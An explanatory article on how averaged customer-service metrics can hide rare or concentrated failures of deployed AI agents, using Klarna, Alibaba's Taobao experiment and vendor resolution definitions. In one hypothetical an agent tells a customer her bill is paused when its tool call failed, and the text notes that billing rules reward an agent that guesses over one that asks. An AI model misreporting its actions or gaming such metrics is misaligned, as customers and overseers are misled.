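# How Average Performance Metrics Hide Rare Failures in Deployed AI Agents

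## Deployment metrics and the claim that an AI agent matches human staff

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that handles a case by itself, conversing with a person and taking actions such as issuing a refund. Many companies now use AI agents in customer service to answer questions that call-centre staff used to answer. They usually judge an agent by a few figures, most of them averages over all the cases in a month or a quarter. A headline metric is a single figure of this kind that the company or the public uses to judge the whole deployment. A company makes a parity claim when it reports that its agent is as good as human staff on a headline metric.

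A claim that an AI agent matches human staff on average can be true even if the agent fails badly at a few kinds of case. Those failures may hardly change an average over millions of conversations, either because the cases are rare or because the metric barely captures what went wrong in them. In customer service, people mostly lose money and time to such failures, but in health advice and driving, where companies also deploy AI, they can be injured or killed.

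### From the first message to the survey

Suppose a customer has returned a pair of shoes but still gets a bill for them. She describes the problem in the chat of the payment company's app. The company's software passes her message to a language model, a program that produces text, along with written instructions, relevant help pages and usually some of her account data. The model produces either a reply or a request to another program, such as checking whether the shop has registered the return. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. This can repeat several times before the agent pauses the bill and tells her. The company decides in advance which actions to allow, so an agent may be able to pause a bill but not cancel a debt.

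Some conversations end with the problem solved. Others end because the customer stops writing, whether or not their problem was solved. In others, the agent transfers the case to a person, which is called escalation. The customer may ask for this, or company rules may require it for certain subjects, such as suspected fraud. After the conversation, the customer may get a short survey.

Companies draw their usual metrics from the survey and from the records of the conversation:

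- Customer satisfaction score (CSAT): the average, or the share of favourable answers, in the survey after the contact.
- Resolution time: the time from the customer's first message until the case closes.
- Resolution rate: the share of cases that the company counts as solved. Definitions vary. One company may wait for the customer to confirm, while another counts every conversation in which nobody asked for a person.
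- Repeat contact: a customer's return about the same issue within a set period, such as a week. A fall in repeat contacts suggests that more customers get an answer the first time. CX Network's *Klarna closer to IPO as AI and automation boost pays off* reads one company's fall in just this way, as a sign of good "first contact resolution".
- Containment: the share of cases that the agent finishes without passing them to human staff.

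Each of these has blind spots of its own, quite apart from the problem of averaging.

### Klarna's parity claim

Klarna is a Swedish payments company that offers "buy now, pay later" credit. In February 2024 it announced the first month's results of a customer service agent that runs on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a profile of the company, lists the results. The agent had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Its customer satisfaction score was "on par" with that of human agents. Customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%, which Klarna attributed to the agent resolving issues more accurately. Klarna also said the agent did the work of 700 full-time staff and expected it to improve that year's profit by $40 million. Fortune (2024) thought the agent had already changed Klarna's approach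 to hiring in a way that favoured only engineers.

Klarna compared the agent with human staff on satisfaction. For time and repeat inquiries, it compared the period after the launch with the period before. The parity claim depends on the satisfaction figure, which is also the least specific in the list. The list doesn't include a score, the number of customers who answered the survey, or how close two scores must be to count as equal.

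An AI agent's measured gains also depend on how good the company's customer service was before. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later conceded on a podcast that the company had not been especially good at phone menus and FAQ pages. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, saw this as a reason other companies have struggled to copy the results. Part of Klarna's early gain may have come from questions that a decent help page would have answered.

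Lunar, a Nordic bank, has made a stronger claim than Klarna's. Its technology chief told Andersen (2026), in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* ("Customers like the AI's manner better than the human one"), that the AI handled 80% of customer sessions without a person. Of those sessions, 70% got the top satisfaction rating in the bank's own measurements, a higher share than when people answered everything. But the sessions that never needed a person are probably the easier ones, while the older figure for staff covers all sessions.

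### The change of course in 2025

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when organising the work, and that the result was "lower quality" (*Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, The Star, 2025). He wanted customers always to be able to reach a human. Klarna had begun recruiting people to log in and work remotely in what he called an "Uber type of setup", and the pilot had two workers at the time.

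Many readers took this as an admission that the AI agent had failed. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, attributed the lower quality to the AI approach. The interview is less clear. Siemiatkowski named investment in human support as the remedy, and he hoped the new recruits would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna used through outside contractors. On the podcast, as March reported, he said the outsourced agents of the past had limited product knowledge and followed rigid templates. So at least some of his complaint seems to have been about cheap human service. If the AI agent was compared mostly with outsourced staff working from templates, being "on par" with them was a fairly modest achievement.

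Klarna denied abandoning its strategy. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first" and that, apart from the freelance service agents, it was still not replacing employees who left. Later in May, Customer Experience Dive (2025) covered Klarna's first-quarter results, in which the company reported steady consumer satisfaction since the agent's launch. Over two years, customer service costs had dropped from $0.32 to $0.19 per transaction. In September, just before Klarna's shares began trading in New York, Siemiatkowski was again more critical, telling Reuters that the company had "probably over indexed a little bit" on cutting costs and had spent six months correcting course, according to The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025).

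Siemiatkowski said on an earnings call that by November the agent was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). Klarna's presentation again described satisfaction with the agent as "on-par" with satisfaction with a human. In May, Klarna had told Customer Experience Dive that response times had improved by 82% and repeat issues had fallen by 25% since launch. The 82% matches a drop from 11 minutes to 2, and the 25% is identical to the figure from February 2024, so the company may have been restating the first month's results rather than reporting new measurements.

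The savings are hard to check from outside. Klarna (2025) reported spending $53 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter, up from $44 million a year earlier, so the $60 million saving is presumably measured against what the same work would have cost with human staff. Fintech Takes (2025), a financial technology newsletter, found in the prospectus for the share sale that these costs fell by $47 million from 2022 to 2023, before the agent existed, and by $37 million from 2023 to 2024, the year it launched. The first drop must have had another cause. None of this shows that the agent did poor work, but it is a reason not to treat falling costs as evidence that the agent was solving customers' problems.

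Klarna's 2026 statements cover its size and plans more than its service quality. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Klarna reported that headcount had fallen 49% since the end of 2022 while revenue had grown 104%. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which the board approved in February 2026, describes surveys after phone and chat contacts that measure CSAT and whether the contact resolved the customer's problem, but it gives no score for either. In November 2026, the company opened a waiting list for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) presents the assistant as a way to hand over everyday admin. The same month, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) still listed Klarna among the companies that had gone back to hiring customer service staff.

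### Simple cases, complex cases and the missing breakdown

Customer satisfaction can hold steady while a chief executive is right to worry about quality, if the agent does well on some cases and badly on others. A case type is a group of cases that share features such as the issue, its urgency, the language or the customer's situation. "Customer asks when a payment is due" and "customer disputes a purchase made by a thief" are two case types. The case mix is the share of each case type in the work that an agent or a team handles. Klarna's agent and staff may have different case mixes, and if the agent gets the easier cases, their average scores are not directly comparable.

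None of the Klarna announcements and earnings statements described here break satisfaction down by case type. The closest evidence is another of Siemiatkowski's podcast remarks, which March quoted, that satisfaction depends on the kind of task. He said, without giving figures, that AI often handles basic tasks such as checking a payment's status more efficiently than people do, while on complex problems satisfaction "tends to be higher with a skilled agent".

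Klarna may well have such figures internally. According to its annual report, it classifies each complaint by primary cause, watches for trends, and compiles monthly reports for senior management. It also sends complex or serious complaints to specialist teams. A company that sorts complaints this way could, with some extra work, publish satisfaction and repeat contact for the same categories.

Without those numbers, outsiders have argued from impressions. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and of an agent that could not handle more complicated and nuanced questions. She thought Klarna had focused on containing costs without considering the longer-term effect on customers, and had lost experienced staff as a result. She called it "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". But she also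 said that many of the questions Klarna gets are repetitive and fairly simple, which makes them ideal for automation.

Klarna disputes that the deployment failed, citing its satisfaction data. It reported no drop in consumer satisfaction after the launch, and parity between the agent and staff more than a year and a half later. On the November call, Siemiatkowski said Klarna still saw "very demonstrable value" from the agent and cited a net promoter score of 73, a measure of how willing customers are to recommend a company. That score covers all of Klarna, including shopping and payment services that customers use without contacting support, so it is weak evidence about the agent. The CSAT figures are more relevant, but they are company-reported averages.

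There is also some evidence that the agent handed off difficult cases quickly. Gergely Orosz, a software engineer and technology writer, tried it in 2024 and found it "underwhelming", as Ivanova recounted. It recited the company's documents exactly and soon passed him to human support, and he likened it to a filter in front of the real service. He also praised it for not making things up. An agent like that would annoy people with complicated problems but seldom give them a wrong answer, and much of the quality of complex service would depend on the human staff. One person's trial cannot establish how the agent treated millions of others, and Klarna may have changed it since.

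The public record is therefore equally consistent with two explanations. The agent may have failed seriously on complex cases while the average hid those failures, or it may have answered simple questions well and handed most of the rest to people, some of them poorly trained. Data on satisfaction and repeat contacts for each case type, with escalated cases shown separately, would help considerably to distinguish between the two.

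### Two meanings of "tail"

People who worry about what an average hides often talk about the tail, a statistical term for the thin end of a distribution. In discussions of AI agents, the term can mean either the rare cases or the cases with the worst outcomes.

Some cases are both rare and especially harmful to get wrong. A woman might write to a payment company because her husband has died and bills for his purchases keep arriving. Few conversations in any month are about a death, but if the agent replies with standard instructions for paying late bills and closes the case, it does far more harm than an ordinary mistake would. Klarna's policy treats bereavement as a possible sign of vulnerability and allows staff to pause payments or write off a debt. Klarna relies on trained employees' judgement to recognise such customers. An agent that failed to recognise one would keep her from the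 staff who have the discretion to help.

In other cases, a routine request leads to an unusually bad outcome. Refunds are one of the most common case types at a payment company, but if the agent sends a $3,000 refund to a stranger's account, that may be one of the worst outcomes of the month. A reviewer who looked only at unusual requests would miss it.

A rare type of case can still involve many people. At the volume Klarna reported for the agent's first month, a case type that made up 1% of the conversations would have come up about 23,000 times.

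## How an average absorbs a failing case type

If Klarna's agent had failed in all 23,000 of those conversations, its overall failure rate for the month would have been just one percentage point higher than if it had handled them all well. Each case counts once in an overall rate, so a case type can affect the rate only in proportion to its share of the cases.

Write *w* for a case type's share of all cases and *f* for the rate at which the agent fails in it. With *n* case types, the overall failure rate *F* is

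F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where the shares add up to 1. If the failure rate in one case type changes and everything else stays the same, *F* moves by *w* times the change. For a case type with a 1% share, a jump from 10% to 50% failures moves the overall rate by 0.4 percentage points.

The formula also works for ratings or handling times, with the average for each case type in place of *f*, and for the effects of a change. *Using Auxiliary Data to Boost Precision in the Analysis of A/B Tests* (2023), a paper on experiments in online education, gives the overall effect of a treatment as the sum of each subgroup's effect multiplied by its share.

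### An agent that beats staff and fails half the urgent cases

Suppose an AI agent and a company's human staff handle the same mix of cases. Of these, 90% are routine, 9% are complicated and 1% are urgent, such as a thief using a customer's card at that moment. The failure rates below are invented.

| Case type | Share of cases | Agent fails | Staff fail | Effect on the gap between agent and staff |
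|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 5% | 6% | −0.90 points |
| Complicated | 9% | 15% | 12% | +0.27 points |
| Urgent | 1% | 50% | 10% | +0.40 points |
| All cases | 100% | 6.35% | 6.58% | −0.23 points |

The company could truthfully report that its agent does slightly better than its staff, since it fails 230 fewer customers in 100,000 cases. The agent fails 900 fewer customers in routine cases, but 270 more in complicated cases and 400 more in urgent cases. In the 1,000 urgent cases, it fails 500 customers, compared with 100 for staff.

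The agent could get much worse at urgent cases before its overall failure rate matched the staff's, which would happen only if it failed 73% of them. If it failed all of them, its overall rate would be 6.85%, about a quarter of a point above the staff's.

These totals count every failure as equally bad. A company could easily reach the opposite conclusion if it gave urgent failures a higher severity weight, which is a number for how bad one kind of failure is relative to another. The totals also hold only if the company finds out about every failure.

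### Dilution and offsetting

Dilution occurs when an effect shrinks in an average because few of the cases show it. To isolate dilution, suppose the agent did exactly as well as staff on routine and complicated cases and still failed half of the urgent ones. Its overall failure rate would be 6.98%, against 6.58% for staff, so a 40-point gap in urgent cases would appear as a 0.4-point gap overall.

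A gap that small is hard to distinguish from luck. If the company compared 10,000 of the agent's cases with 10,000 of the staff's, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.4 points or more in about one comparison in four. But in the 100 urgent cases on each side, the agent would fail about 50 and the staff about 10, a difference that chance would almost never produce. Including the other 9,900 cases on each side weakens the evidence.

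Companies that test changes to their websites have the same problem. Many users in a test never encounter the change, and *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) points out that they contribute exactly zero to the measured effect. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes a common remedy called triggered analysis, which counts only the users whom the change affected. Including the others can occasionally help, if their behaviour varies so little that it makes the estimate less noisy.

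Dilution also weakens the incentive to fix the problem. Cutting the agent's urgent failures from 50% to the staff's 10% would improve its overall rate by 0.4 points. A team could get the same improvement by cutting routine failures from 5% to about 4.6%. If the company judges the team by the overall rate, the team has no reason to prefer the first project, and the second may well be easier.

Offsetting happens when gains in some case types cancel a loss in another. In the example, the agent's advantage of one percentage point on routine cases adds 0.90 points to its overall average because routine cases are so common. This is more than the 0.67 points it loses on complicated and urgent cases combined.

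A bigger sample helps with dilution but not with offsetting. With ten million cases, a company could precisely measure a diluted gap of 0.4 points. But when gains offset the loss, the overall gap does favour the agent, and more data will only confirm it. The average works for a manager who wants to know how many failures the company will have to clean up in total, but it is a poor guide for a customer with an urgent problem, who doesn't benefit from the routine cases that went well.

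Medical imaging researchers described the problem before companies had AI agents of this kind. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) used the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases. Larger subsets can dominate measures such as accuracy, and the researchers found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a system with high overall accuracy that consistently misses a rare but aggressive cancer. The table above leaves out a further difficulty, which is that a company can't report a failure rate for a case type it has never thought to separate.

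Some developers of customer service agents have taken the warning seriously. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) reports a week-long test of a deployed agent on about 15,500 customers, with a similar number served by staff alone. The agent completed 45% of sessions without staff stepping in, and staff time per customer fell 39%, from 227 seconds to 139. Graders who did not know which group a session came from found no significant difference in how correctly it was resolved.

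This parity claim has better evidence than most, but Borovkov and colleagues caution that as automation reaches rarer scenarios with few examples to learn from, the agent can get worse in ways that are "hard to detect in aggregated metrics". They sort sessions into clusters by issue and monitor each cluster separately. If quality drops in one cluster, the system stops acting alone there and goes back to suggesting actions for staff to approve. Clusters with too few examples stay in that mode from the start.

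### The Alibaba experiment

Dilution and offsetting both occurred when Alibaba tested an AI agent on Taobao, its main online marketplace, in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results of the test, which covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats.

A Taobao customer with a problem first gets a simple rule-based chatbot. If that doesn't help, the chat goes to a remote worker, who follows standard procedures laid out as decision trees. Alibaba classified each chat as eligible or ineligible for the agent. Eligible chats concerned standardised issues and made up 5.8% of the total. In these, the agent used a language model to identify the problem from the order and chat history, ask follow-up questions and apply the standard procedures.

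A worker supervised each of the agent's chats and could take over at any point. Because nobody can follow several chats closely at once, Alibaba added two monitoring programs. One checked for frustration and other negative emotions, and the other checked for requests the agent could no longer handle. Either could escalate the chat to the worker.

Alibaba used employee ID numbers to randomly assign 302 workers to the agent and 345 to a control group, who handled all their chats themselves. The agent ran for 17 days. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed from the two weeks before, so that lasting differences between workers would not affect the comparison. Customers rated about 17% of chats on a scale of 1 to 5. Alibaba also counted repeat contacts, which followed 43% of chats within seven days.

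The table gives the changes for workers with the agent, relative to the control group. An asterisk marks those that were not statistically significant.

| Chats | Share | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | −3.2% | +0.3 points* | +0.055* |
| Eligible for the agent | 5.8% | −16.8% | +2.3 points* | −0.412 |
| Ineligible | 94.2% | −1.8% | +0.2 points* | +0.091 |

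Ratings in the eligible chats fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale, but someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the agent saved a little time without making service worse for customers.

The weighted-average formula shows roughly how the overall rating absorbed that loss. The eligible chats contribute 0.058 × −0.412, or −0.024 points, to the overall rating. The ineligible chats contribute 0.942 × 0.091, or +0.086. The sum is +0.062, close to the 0.055 that Wang and colleagues estimated for all chats. The match is only approximate because the regressions use each worker's daily average, so a day with five chats can count as much as a day with fifty. The rating estimates also exclude worker-days without rated chats, which includes more than half of the worker-days with eligible chats.

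Dilution alone would have hidden the loss, because the eligible chats lowered the overall rating by 0.024 points, which is less than the estimate's standard error (its typical sampling error) of 0.033 points. Offsetting then turned the small overall loss into a small gain. A rise of about 0.025 points in the ineligible chats' ratings would have canceled the loss, and they rose by more than three times that.

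The agent seems to have caused the gain in the ineligible chats, even though it never took part in them. Workers with the agent switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat attending to something else. They handled no fewer chats at once, so Wang and colleagues infer that the agent took over some of their work and left them more attention for the rest. Pay may also have contributed. Workers earned a quality bonus on ineligible chats, whereas the description of pay for eligible chats mentions only volume.

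Alibaba could reasonably accept this tradeoff. But the customers whose ratings fell had different problems from those whose ratings rose, and the overall figure doesn't show that any ratings fell.

The agent may have left somewhat more eligible problems unsolved than staff did. Wang and colleagues describe the effect on repeat contacts as limited, and the increase of 2.3 points in eligible chats was not significant in their main analysis. When they used hourly instead of daily averages, the increase was 2.5 points and significant. Averaged over all chats, an increase of that size is less than 0.15 points.

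### Results by kind of escalation

Wang and colleagues then divided 11,069 of the agent's eligible chats by whether a worker took over and, if so, why. They compared each group with similar eligible chats that control workers had handled from start to finish. The last column shows each group's share multiplied by its rating change.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating | Share × rating change |
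|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | +0.4 points* | −0.007* | −0.003 |
| Program detected frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 | −0.080 |
| Worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points* | −0.524 | −0.064 |
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.6 points* | −0.858 | −0.300 |

The duration percentages are from Wang and colleagues, but they come from a logarithmic scale, where large changes don't convert directly to percentages. Chats with detected frustration actually took about 50% longer than the comparison chats, and chats the agent finished alone took about 48% less time.

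When a request was too difficult for the agent, the handover worked. The chat took longer, but customers were about as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start, and no more likely to come back.

The chats with detected frustration went worst on every measure. They took the longest, led to more repeat contacts and were rated almost a full point lower. But they barely affect the average, because they make up 8.6% of the eligible chats and only about 0.5% of what a worker with the agent handled. An extra 6 percentage points of repeat contacts in this group would add 0.03 points to the overall rate.

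Workers also put less effort into these chats after taking over. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation, and were less likely to volunteer explanations or follow up, though measures of empathy were about the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on conversations they thought they could not save. The frustration alarm tended to go off late in the chat, after bad feeling had built up, while workers who took over on their own initiative usually did so earlier.

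Most of the rating loss came from outside this small, unhappy group. The last column adds up to about −0.45, near the −0.41 for eligible chats as a whole, and chats that the agent finished alone account for about two-thirds of the sum. Customers in those chats were no more likely to return with the same problem, yet they rated the service 0.858 points lower. Wang and colleagues think they were probably reacting to how the agent communicated rather than to whether it solved the problem.

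A few of the Alibaba agent's conversations went badly wrong, and far more that seemed successful left customers less satisfied. A company that looked only for rare, serious failures would have missed most of the drop in ratings.

### How selection affects the escalation results

The randomised comparison supports the result for eligible chats as a group much better than it supports the figures for each kind of escalation. Alibaba assigned workers at random and labelled chats as eligible in both groups. Customer frustration was not randomised, and the escalation groups formed only after the agent had begun to act, partly because of what it did.

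To find comparison chats, Wang and colleagues matched on the kind of issue, the customer's history, the tone and urgency of the first message, and the worker's earlier performance. This matching can make the chats similar only at the start. A program selected the agent's chats in which the customer had become frustrated, but no similar filter selected the human-handled chats.

Suppose the agent and human staff were equally good, and with each, one customer in ten became frustrated and gave a 2 while the other nine gave a 4. Both would average 3.8. If an analyst compared the agent's frustrated customers with the average customer of human staff, the agent would seem to have lowered ratings by 1.8 points, even though it performed as well as the staff. Some of the 0.928-point loss probably comes from this kind of mismatched comparison. The estimate also rests on only 446 rated chats across both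 groups.

Statisticians call frustration here a post-treatment variable, meaning one that the treatment can change. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns that comparing treated and untreated people with the same value of such a variable generally doesn't reveal a causal effect. The matching at Alibaba is even looser, because the human-handled chats were not selected for frustration.

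In *Post-treatment problems*, Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre (2025) work out what analysts can still learn from an experiment about a group like this. Analysts know the outcomes of customers who became frustrated with the agent. They don't know how those customers would have fared with a human, because they can't tell which people in the control group would have lost patience with an agent. Without further assumptions, they can only consider the extremes, in which those people had the best or the worst outcomes in the control group.

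For repeat contacts, the extreme cases rule out almost nothing. If the rate among eligible chats was near the 43% for all chats, anywhere from none to all of the missing 8.6% of customers could have been people who would have come back anyway. The matching narrows this range only if we assume it captured whatever makes a customer likely to become frustrated.

Hazlett and colleagues also use the weighted average to work backwards from the effect on everyone to the effect on one group. Doing the same for Alibaba helps interpret the more surprising finding. If the agent had lowered ratings only among the customers whose frustration the program detected, that 8.6% would have had to lose 4.8 points each to pull down the average for all eligible chats by 0.412 points. A five-point scale allows a loss of at most 4.

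Frustrated customers seem to have answered the survey more often, so they may have supplied more than 8.6% of the ratings. Even if they supplied 15%, their ratings would have had to fall by an average of 2.7 points to account for the whole 0.412-point loss. A drop that large would take a customer from Taobao's average of 3.57 to below the bottom of the scale. The 0.412 estimate has a margin of error, and frustrated customers alone could explain a much smaller loss. But if the estimate is accurate, ratings also fell among other customers.

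Selection also favours the agent in the chats it finished alone, because that group excludes every conversation in which a program raised an alarm or a worker saw trouble coming. The remaining chats should have received better ratings than a typical human-handled chat, but they received much worse ones. The evidence that the loss spread well beyond the frustrated customers is therefore stronger than the evidence for the figure of 0.928 for those customers.

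The apparent success of early takeovers deserves more caution, because workers chose which chats to take over and may have chosen the ones they thought they could rescue. Taking over earlier might well help, but the experiment did not randomize the timing.

An analyst can avoid the problem by defining case types by what is known before anyone replies, such as the reason for a customer's message. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas ran a year-long experiment with 138 human customer service agents and over 250,000 conversations. Agents who got suggested replies from an AI system answered 22% faster, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. Customer sentiment improved notably among people who wanted to cancel a subscription, but barely among those making a repeat complaint. Many of those complaints came from recurring faults, such as delivery problems,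 that a better-worded message couldn't fix.

Alibaba's agent was also a 2024 system, and newer models handle complaints better, at least in simulation. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) built 2,500 complaint scenarios from real exchanges on X and tested models on simulated customers who revealed the details of their complaints gradually. In the retail scenarios, 22% of customers broke off conversations with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, compared with 3% for GPT-5, from 2025, and 14% for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On a five-point scale of how well the models handled complaints, GPT-4o scored 3.0 and the other two about 3.7. GPT-5 was the main judge, including of its own conversations, so Ng and colleagues checked the rankings with three other models.

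The losses at Alibaba might therefore be smaller with a current model. The newer models still had trouble finding out what had gone wrong, and often offered compensation before they understood the complaint. They did substantially better when Ng and colleagues gave them the customer's full story at the start. All 2,500 scenarios are complaints, so the scores include no results from routine questions that could offset poor results on complaints.

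## What satisfaction scores, resolution rates and handling times leave out

A failure lowers an average only if someone records it as a failure. Take the customer who returned her shoes and still got a bill. Suppose the agent tells her it has paused the bill, but its request to the billing program failed and nobody noticed. She thanks the agent, gives it five stars and closes the app after two minutes. The company records a satisfied customer, a solved case and a short handling time. Three weeks later she gets a late fee and phones the company, and a member of staff opens a new case.

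### Who answers the survey

Most customers ignore satisfaction surveys, so a CSAT score depends on who answers. Suppose 800 of 1,000 customers are satisfied, and 20% of the satisfied customers respond but only 10% of the dissatisfied ones do. The survey then gets 160 satisfied and 20 dissatisfied responses, for a score of 89%. If the response rates were swapped, the score would be 67%.

The company can't see these response rates. It knows only that 160 people were satisfied, 20 were not and 820 didn't answer. If all 820 were dissatisfied, the true satisfaction rate would be 16%, and if all of them were satisfied, it would be 98%. Neither extreme is likely, but the data alone allow anything in between. Surveying a million customers at the same 18% response rate would leave the range just as wide.

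*Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019), a paper on surveys at LinkedIn, defines non-response bias as the average for the whole population minus the average for those who answered. With a response rate of *r*, this works out as

bias = (1 − r) × (average of non-respondents − average of respondents)

In the example, 78% of the silent customers are satisfied, so the bias is 0.82 × (78.0 − 88.9), or about −9 points. The error grows as fewer people answer and as the two groups differ more. In LinkedIn's case, only about 0.6% answered, and active job seekers were more likely to respond and answered very differently from others.

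Comparing an agent with staff is harder still, because unhappy customers may answer surveys about a machine at a different rate from surveys about a person. If the agent satisfied only 70% of its customers, and just under 6% of the dissatisfied ones answered, its survey would also show 89%. The overall response rate would be about 16% instead of 18%, which a careful analyst might notice. At Alibaba, where customers rated 17% of chats, Wang and colleagues found similar response rates for workers with and without the agent. This is limited reassurance, because the agent's chats were such a small share of the total that a change in who rated them would barely have affected the response rate.

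### Do angry customers answer more or less?

Most evidence from customer support suggests that satisfied customers are more likely to answer surveys. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018) studied about 167,000 chats between Samsung customers and human staff. Only 16.2% of customers answered the survey, and 79.7% of those gave three stars or more. The researchers trained a model on the rated chats to recognise dissatisfied customers, then applied it to the unrated ones. It predicted that only 45.5% of the customers who didn't answer would have given three stars or more. Combining the actual and predicted ratings lowers the share for all customers to about 51%.

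Going by its reported accuracy, the model wrongly flagged as dissatisfied at least a fifth of the customers who were not. Correcting for this barely changes the estimate, because the dissatisfied customers it missed roughly cancel out the ones it wrongly flagged. But the correction assumes that the model was as accurate on unrated chats as on rated ones. When three people read 100 unrated chats, their majority verdicts agreed with the model's only modestly (a kappa of 0.296, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the direction of the bias is more believable than its size.

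More recent studies use language models as graders. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), the predicted satisfaction score averaged 3.62 in 537 sessions with a survey answer and 2.91 in 8,343 sessions without one. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) covers 70,000 support conversations at a company that makes fundraising software for nonprofits. Customers rated 5.55% of the conversations, and those who did were only somewhat more positive than the rest, a much smaller difference than in the first study. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* found that eBay traders were also more likely to post feedback when satisfied, although buyers and sellers there rate each other and may return favours.

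Other evidence suggests the opposite, that dissatisfied people are more likely to respond. At Alibaba, visibly frustrated customers seem to have answered more often. Researchers writing for 360info found that buyers of bad products are more likely to speak up, while many satisfied buyers of good ones stay silent. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) used the dates on which US government employees answered a staff survey to estimate who had not responded, and concluded that dissatisfied employees were probably more likely to take part. Adjusting for race, gender, occupation and workplace did not reveal this, so companies may not be able to correct a biased survey by reweighting it. But employees with a grievance may expect a staff survey to change something, and a customer leaving a chat has less reason to expect that.

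A company can't assume that its satisfaction score is too high. It could check by contacting a random sample of the customers who didn't respond and working hard to get answers from them.

Low response rates can also leave whole types of cases almost absent from satisfaction scores. Samsung's service was for products sold in the United States, but thousands of people used it from India, Canada, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. Only 1–3% of users in those countries answered the survey. If an agent served these customers badly, the scores would include very few of their ratings.

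A satisfaction score also depends on which ratings count as satisfied. Intercom's *Reporting metrics & attributes*, part of the documentation for the customer service agent Fin, defines CSAT as the share of rated conversations that received one of the two happiest faces out of five. Park and colleagues included three-star ratings and got 79.7% for Samsung's respondents. Under a rule like Intercom's, the score would have been 68.1%.

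Even if every customer answered the survey honestly, satisfaction scores would measure only what customers believed when they answered. The woman with the shoes was satisfied because the agent had told her something false. A customer who gets the wrong deadline for a return may also be pleased with the quick reply, and discover the mistake only when the shop refuses the parcel. Some customers also give low ratings because they dislike a correct answer.

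### How vendors count silent customers

To calculate a resolution rate, a company needs a rule for how to count customers who stop replying. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, says that the definition of resolution "varies wildly" across the market. The table compares Zendesk's rules with those in Intercom's *Fin pricing* and Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness*, which covers agents built with Copilot Studio.

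| What the customer does | Intercom | Zendesk | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms that the answer helped | Confirmed resolution | Verified resolution, if a language model agrees after 72 hours | Resolved confirmed |
| Falls silent after an answer | Assumed resolution after 24 hours | After 72 hours, a language model decides between verified and contained resolution | Resolved implied when the session times out |
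| Asks for a person | Escalated | Assisted escalation | Escalated |

Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its AI agent, Fin, whether or not the customer confirmed it. According to its documentation, if a frustrated customer just leaves after Fin's answer, Intercom counts an assumed resolution and bills for it. Intercom does not charge if Fin detects the frustration and hands the customer to a person, or if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

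Customers who leave after a clarifying question are counted differently. If Fin asks which order the customer means and gets no reply, Intercom treats the conversation as abandoned and doesn't charge for it. Microsoft likewise counts a session as abandoned if the customer leaves while the agent is waiting for input. So a customer who leaves can count as a success or a failure, depending on the agent's last message. If a customer is about to give up anyway, an agent that guesses at an answer will score better than one that asks a sensible question.

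Zendesk also bills by resolution, but since May 2026 only verified resolutions have counted against the allowance that a company pays for. This removes some of the financial reward for counting a customer's silence as a resolution. However, Zendesk still records a conversation that fails the language model's check as a "contained resolution", and a manager who adds contained and verified resolutions together will count it as a success.

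When customers give up, assumed resolutions can rise while confirmed resolutions fall. Suppose that of 1,000 customers, 300 confirm that they got help, 350 fall silent after an answer, 100 fall silent after a question and 250 ask for a person. The confirmed rate is 30%, and the combined rate, which also counts the 350 who fell silent after an answer, is 65%. Now suppose the company makes the button for reaching a person harder to find, and 50 of the 250 give up after an answer instead. The confirmed rate stays at 30%, but the combined rate rises to 70%, although the agent hasn't helped any more customers. If some customers who would have confirmed that they got help instead leave in irritation after an answer, the confirmed rate falls and the combined rate stays the same.

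The confirmed rate is usually too low, because many people who get a good answer close the window without confirming that it helped. One user in an Intercom forum thread, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, reported that confirmed resolutions had risen from 15% to almost 30% after Fin learned from the company's old conversations. Intercom put Fin's average resolution rate across more than 7,000 customer teams at 67% in 2026, including assumed resolutions. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* leaves out assumed resolutions and describes Intercom as charging only when a customer confirms that the answer worked.

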